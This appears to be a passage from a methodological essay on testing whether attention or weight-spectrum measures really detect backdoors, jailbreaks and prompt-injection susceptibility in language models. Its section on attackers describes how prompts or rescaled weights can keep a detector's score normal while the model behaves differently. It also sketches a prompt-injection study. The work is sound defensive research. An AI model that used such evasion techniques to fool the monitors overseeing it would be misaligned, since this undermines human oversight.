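Choosing the layer and the measure in advance matters because a search through many features will nearly always find some correlation, even if only by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because the usual analysis tested many brain regions without correcting for their number, some appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The paper reproduces the mistake with a BERT model that has random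 weights and so has learned nothing. Some of the model's components still appeared to correlate significantly with whether a film review was positive.

The same problem affects comparisons between models. With 10 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to reach the conventional 5% significance level. Suppose a researcher tries 128 features, as many as the tool-call guardrail computes. If the features are independent and unrelated to the behavior, about six of them will exceed 0.63 by chance. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the 5% by the number of features, which raises the required correlation to about 0.90.

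| | One feature fixed in advance | Best of 128 features |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation required with 10 models | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 10 models | About 33% | About 1% |
| Models needed for an 80% chance of detecting it | About 29 | About 67 |

Statistical power is the chance of detecting an effect that exists. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) reports that experiments with low power are common in language research and make exaggerated findings more likely. For example, the table shows that if the true correlation is 0.5, a study of 10 models can reach significance only by overestimating it. A study of this size that finds no significant correlation is also weak evidence against a link.

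Bonferroni's correction is too strict when features are correlated, as measures from neighboring layers often are. Researchers can instead shuffle the behavior scores among the models thousands of times and record the highest correlation of any feature each time. The highest correlation in the real data should exceed 95% of these values. Researchers can also choose the feature on one set of models and test it on another, which brings the required correlation back to 0.63 for 10 new models. Either way, the count of features has to include those they tried and abandoned.

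### Comparing with cheap rivals

A spectral measure is useful only if it improves on measures that are easier to obtain. For inputs and answers, these baselines include text length, a word-frequency classifier, the model's uncertainty about its output, average self-attention and sink scores. For whole models, they include size, release date and general benchmark scores. For weight updates, the obvious baseline is the update's size, which can be computed without a singular value decomposition. Among Paul's adapters trained to prefer harmful answers, the update's size and the number of training steps each had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with harmful compliance. More training steps may have increased both the update's size and harmful compliance.

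Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) show in *False Sense of Security* how strong a simple text classifier can be. They trained probes on hidden states to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, and the probes were more than 98% accurate on data of the same kind as their training data. A Naive Bayes classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate, usually above 95%.

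Running the model and observing its behavior is often the strongest baseline. In the backdoor study, a behavioral check revealed more backdoors than the weights did, and it needed only twelve passes through the models. A fair comparison would give one predictor all the baselines that take little compute, give another the same baselines plus the spectral measure, and compare their errors on new data.

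### Controls that keep the training and remove the behavior

The best control for a weight update repeats the training but removes what the data was meant to teach, as Altaf did by swapping half the preference labels. Paul's study needed such a control.

Researchers should check that a control contains the misleading cue. The backdoor study included clean models trained on the same unusual host names as the backdoored ones, to test whether the reviewer was reacting only to those names. But only 2 of the 736 weight summaries for these clean models listed the word "invalid", so the control hardly tested for this.

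Probes need controls for their own capacity to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned each word a random label and trained probes to predict it. A probe can do this only by memorising words. They call the difference between accuracy on the real task and on the random one selectivity:

| Probe for parts of speech | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
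|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes are equally accurate, but the neural network probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about the model, because that probe could be nearly as accurate with meaningless labels.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts this idea to control for position. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. Position is a confounder because earlier states help more often. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so position alone can't explain the real probes' advantage over it. For Llama 3.1 8B, that advantage averages 0.284 AUROC.

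Studies of attention spectra could control for length by shuffling right and wrong labels among answers with the same number of tokens. Jailbreak studies could shuffle outcomes within each prompt format. Otherwise, if poetic prompts succeed more often, a detector that only recognises poetry would appear to predict jailbreak success.

Another useful control is to run the whole analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Its attention matrices still depend on the text, so a detector that works equally well on them is responding to the text rather than to anything the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests resetting one block at a time or using partly trained versions of the model to help show where and when the signal appears.

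### Holding out whole groups

Splitting one dataset at random puts near-copies of the training examples into the test set. When Wang and colleagues tested their probes on collections of malicious prompts they had kept out of training, accuracy fell from above 98% to between 0% and 43%.

The researchers then changed the prompts to find out what the probes had learned. They replaced the harmful part of each request but kept its structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labeled 63% to 92% of these harmless requests malicious. When the researchers also reworded the requests, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes had mostly learned the phrasing of the malicious datasets. These experiments used hidden states, but a probe on attention could also learn phrasing instead of harmfulness.

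Tests across models need to hold out whole model families and also examine variation within each family, because the trend across all models can be the opposite of the trend within families, as Martin and Mahoney found with alpha. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 image classifiers and compared 40 measures with the gap between training and test performance. They changed one setting at a time, such as depth or batch size, computed the rank correlation for each setting and averaged the results. A hypothetical measure that reflected only depth would have an overall correlation of 0.362 with the gap, but only 0.11 by this method.

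One of the tested measures, a theoretical bound based on each layer's largest singular value, correlated strongly in the wrong direction. A spectral measure therefore needs to be tested experimentally even when a mathematical argument supports it.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the measure

An attacker who knows the formula for the spectral measure can search for prompts that divert the model while keeping the measure in its normal range. The test should give someone this task, with a stated number of attempts, after the defender has fixed the alarm threshold. Researchers should report how often attacks succeed without raising an alarm.

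An even easier option for publishers of weights is to double the value weights in an attention block and halve its output weights. The two changes cancel, so the model behaves exactly as before, but both matrices have different singular values. A more elaborate transformation of the value weights, undone in the output weights, can also change the shape of each spectrum. A detector that examines the matrices separately may therefore give different results for models that behave identically. Computing the spectrum of the matrices' product avoids this particular trick.

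### Changing the spectrum or the behavior alone

Even a correlation that survives all these tests may not be causal. Jiang and colleagues distinguish a training setting that changes the measure, which then changes the outcome, from one that changes both while the measure has no effect on the outcome. Interventions can help separate these cases.

One intervention changes the attention matrix's spectrum but preserves the rest of the computation. Suppose three tokens have the values 4, 2 and 3, and the third token divides its attention among them as 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The head's output for that token is 3.0, and shares of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 would give the same output. Switching to these shares raises the matrix's third eigenvalue from 0.2 to 0.8 without changing anything the model computes afterwards.

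*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that different attention weights can generally produce the same output when a text has sufficiently more tokens than a value vector has entries. The proof covers models without a causal mask. A mask leaves less room for alternatives, because each token can redistribute attention only among itself and earlier tokens. With value vectors of 128 numbers, the first 129 rows of the attention matrix generally have no alternatives, while row 1,000 can vary in at least 871 independent directions without changing the output.

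Such an edit cannot change the model's behavior, so if it moves a detector's score from normal to suspicious, the score does not determine the behavior. The score could still be a good predictor in practice, because the edit may produce attention weights that the model would never compute on its own. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) therefore counts alternative attention weights only if the head's own queries and keys could produce them.

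Brunner and colleagues also propose removing the part of the attention matrix that has no effect on the output, and they call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, ordinary attention to separator tokens peaks in the middle layers, but effective attention has no such peak. Researchers could recompute a sink score or spectrum from effective attention and see whether it still predicts errors. Effective attention can have negative entries, which makes the usual graph measures hard to apply. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) defines a version whose rows are again nonnegative and sum to one.

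The other intervention changes the behavior and preserves the spectrum. Researchers can do this easily for weight updates by keeping the singular values and replacing the directions. It is harder for attention, because changing a head's value weights doesn't change that head's own attention matrix but does alter the vectors that later layers use to compute theirs. The researcher would have to hold the later matrices at their recorded values, which again puts the model in an artificial state.

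| Intervention | If the behavior changes | If the behavior stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Change the spectrum | The spectrum may matter, provided that an equally large edit preserving it has less effect | This change in the spectrum was not enough to alter the behavior |
| Preserve the spectrum and change something else | The measure can miss real changes in behavior | Weak evidence for a link, because another edit might succeed |

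Clean results are rare because changing a matrix's spectrum always changes its entries, which also determine which tokens the model attends to. Other parts of the network can also compensate when researchers disable a component, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes, so unchanged behavior does not prove that the component was irrelevant.

According to Jiang and colleagues, training a model with a penalty on the spectrum has two problems. The penalty may make training harder in unrelated ways, and if it doesn't affect the outcome, ordinary training may already have been controlling the same property.

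### A study of how easily unseen models are manipulated

A full study could test whether an attention measure computed only on harmless texts predicts how many prompt injections a model will follow. The restriction to harmless texts matters because a tester who runs attacks can count the successes instead of predicting them. The study would also have to keep the developer's prompt constant, because changing it nearly reversed the order of the models in the BASIS experiments.

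The researchers choose one measure and one layer using models from five families, then test that choice on 60 models from 20 other families, with three from each. If models within a family correlate at 0.7 on both the measure and the attack success rate, these 60 models provide about as much information as 30 unrelated ones. That is just enough for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

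The researchers publish a forecast for every model before attacking it. Each model then receives 500 injections of types that were not used to choose the measure. An injection succeeds if the model carries out the hidden instruction, and people check a sample of these judgments. With 500 attempts, the standard error of the success rate is at most 2.2 percentage points. The models also do the same tasks without injections, so that the researchers can use a rule set in advance to exclude any model too weak to do them.

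The main baselines for a spectral measure are the model's size, its instruction-following score and a quick trial of 20 familiar injections. The trial would be hard to beat. If true success rates average 50% across models, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the results of 20 attacks would correlate at about 0.89 with the true rates for the same attack types. The trial may predict less well for new attack types, so a spectral measure would have its best chance of outperforming it there. The study should also report average sink scores and the share of attention on the developer's prompt, to show whether the spectrum adds anything to simpler attention measures.

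**Result that would count against the claim.** The main outcome is the correlation that remains after controlling for the three main alternative explanations. A value near zero would count against the measure even if the raw correlation were high, because the raw correlation could come from model size. A trend that reversed within model families would also count against it. With this sample, a result of exactly zero would rule out a remaining correlation above about 0.4, but not a weaker one.

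A second experiment on the same models could replace the plain developer prompt with a protective one and, as a control, with neutral text of the same length. If the measure tracks susceptibility, it should change more under the protective prompt than under the neutral text, and the change should be largest in the models whose attack success rates fall most.

### When weaker evidence is enough

A measure that only decides what people or slower tests examine first can be worth using without passing all of these tests. The detector in the earlier example has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, it flags 90 attacks and 4,995 harmless inputs out of 100,000, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

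This detector would be unusable if every alarm blocked a request. The false positive rate would have to fall to 0.09% for half the alarms to be correct. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 3,300 harmless inputs with no false alarms, more than many test sets contain.

The same numbers look much better if alarms only select inputs for review. Reviewing the 5,085 flagged inputs finds 90 attacks, while reviewing the same number of random inputs would find about five. Reviewers don't need to know why the measure works or whether the spectrum causes the behavior.

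The measure also has to find more attacks than a baseline that needs little compute would for the same number of reviews, on data that resembles current use. The operator has to notice when the measure stops working, and random checks of unflagged inputs are a poor way to do this. Only 10 of the 94,915 unflagged inputs in the example are attacks, so a random check of 1,000 would find one only about a tenth of the time. Inserting known attacks into the traffic and counting how many the detector flags is far more efficient, although it can't show how the detector handles attacks that nobody has thought of.

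The lower standard of evidence applies only when a score is used to raise an alarm. Using a low score to skip the usual tests of a model or adapter amounts to claiming that it is safe, which requires the full evidence. For example, Paul's classifier rated every adapter made by direct insertion as less drifted than every DPO adapter, so anyone using it to clear adapters would have approved models that could no longer write a coherent sentence.
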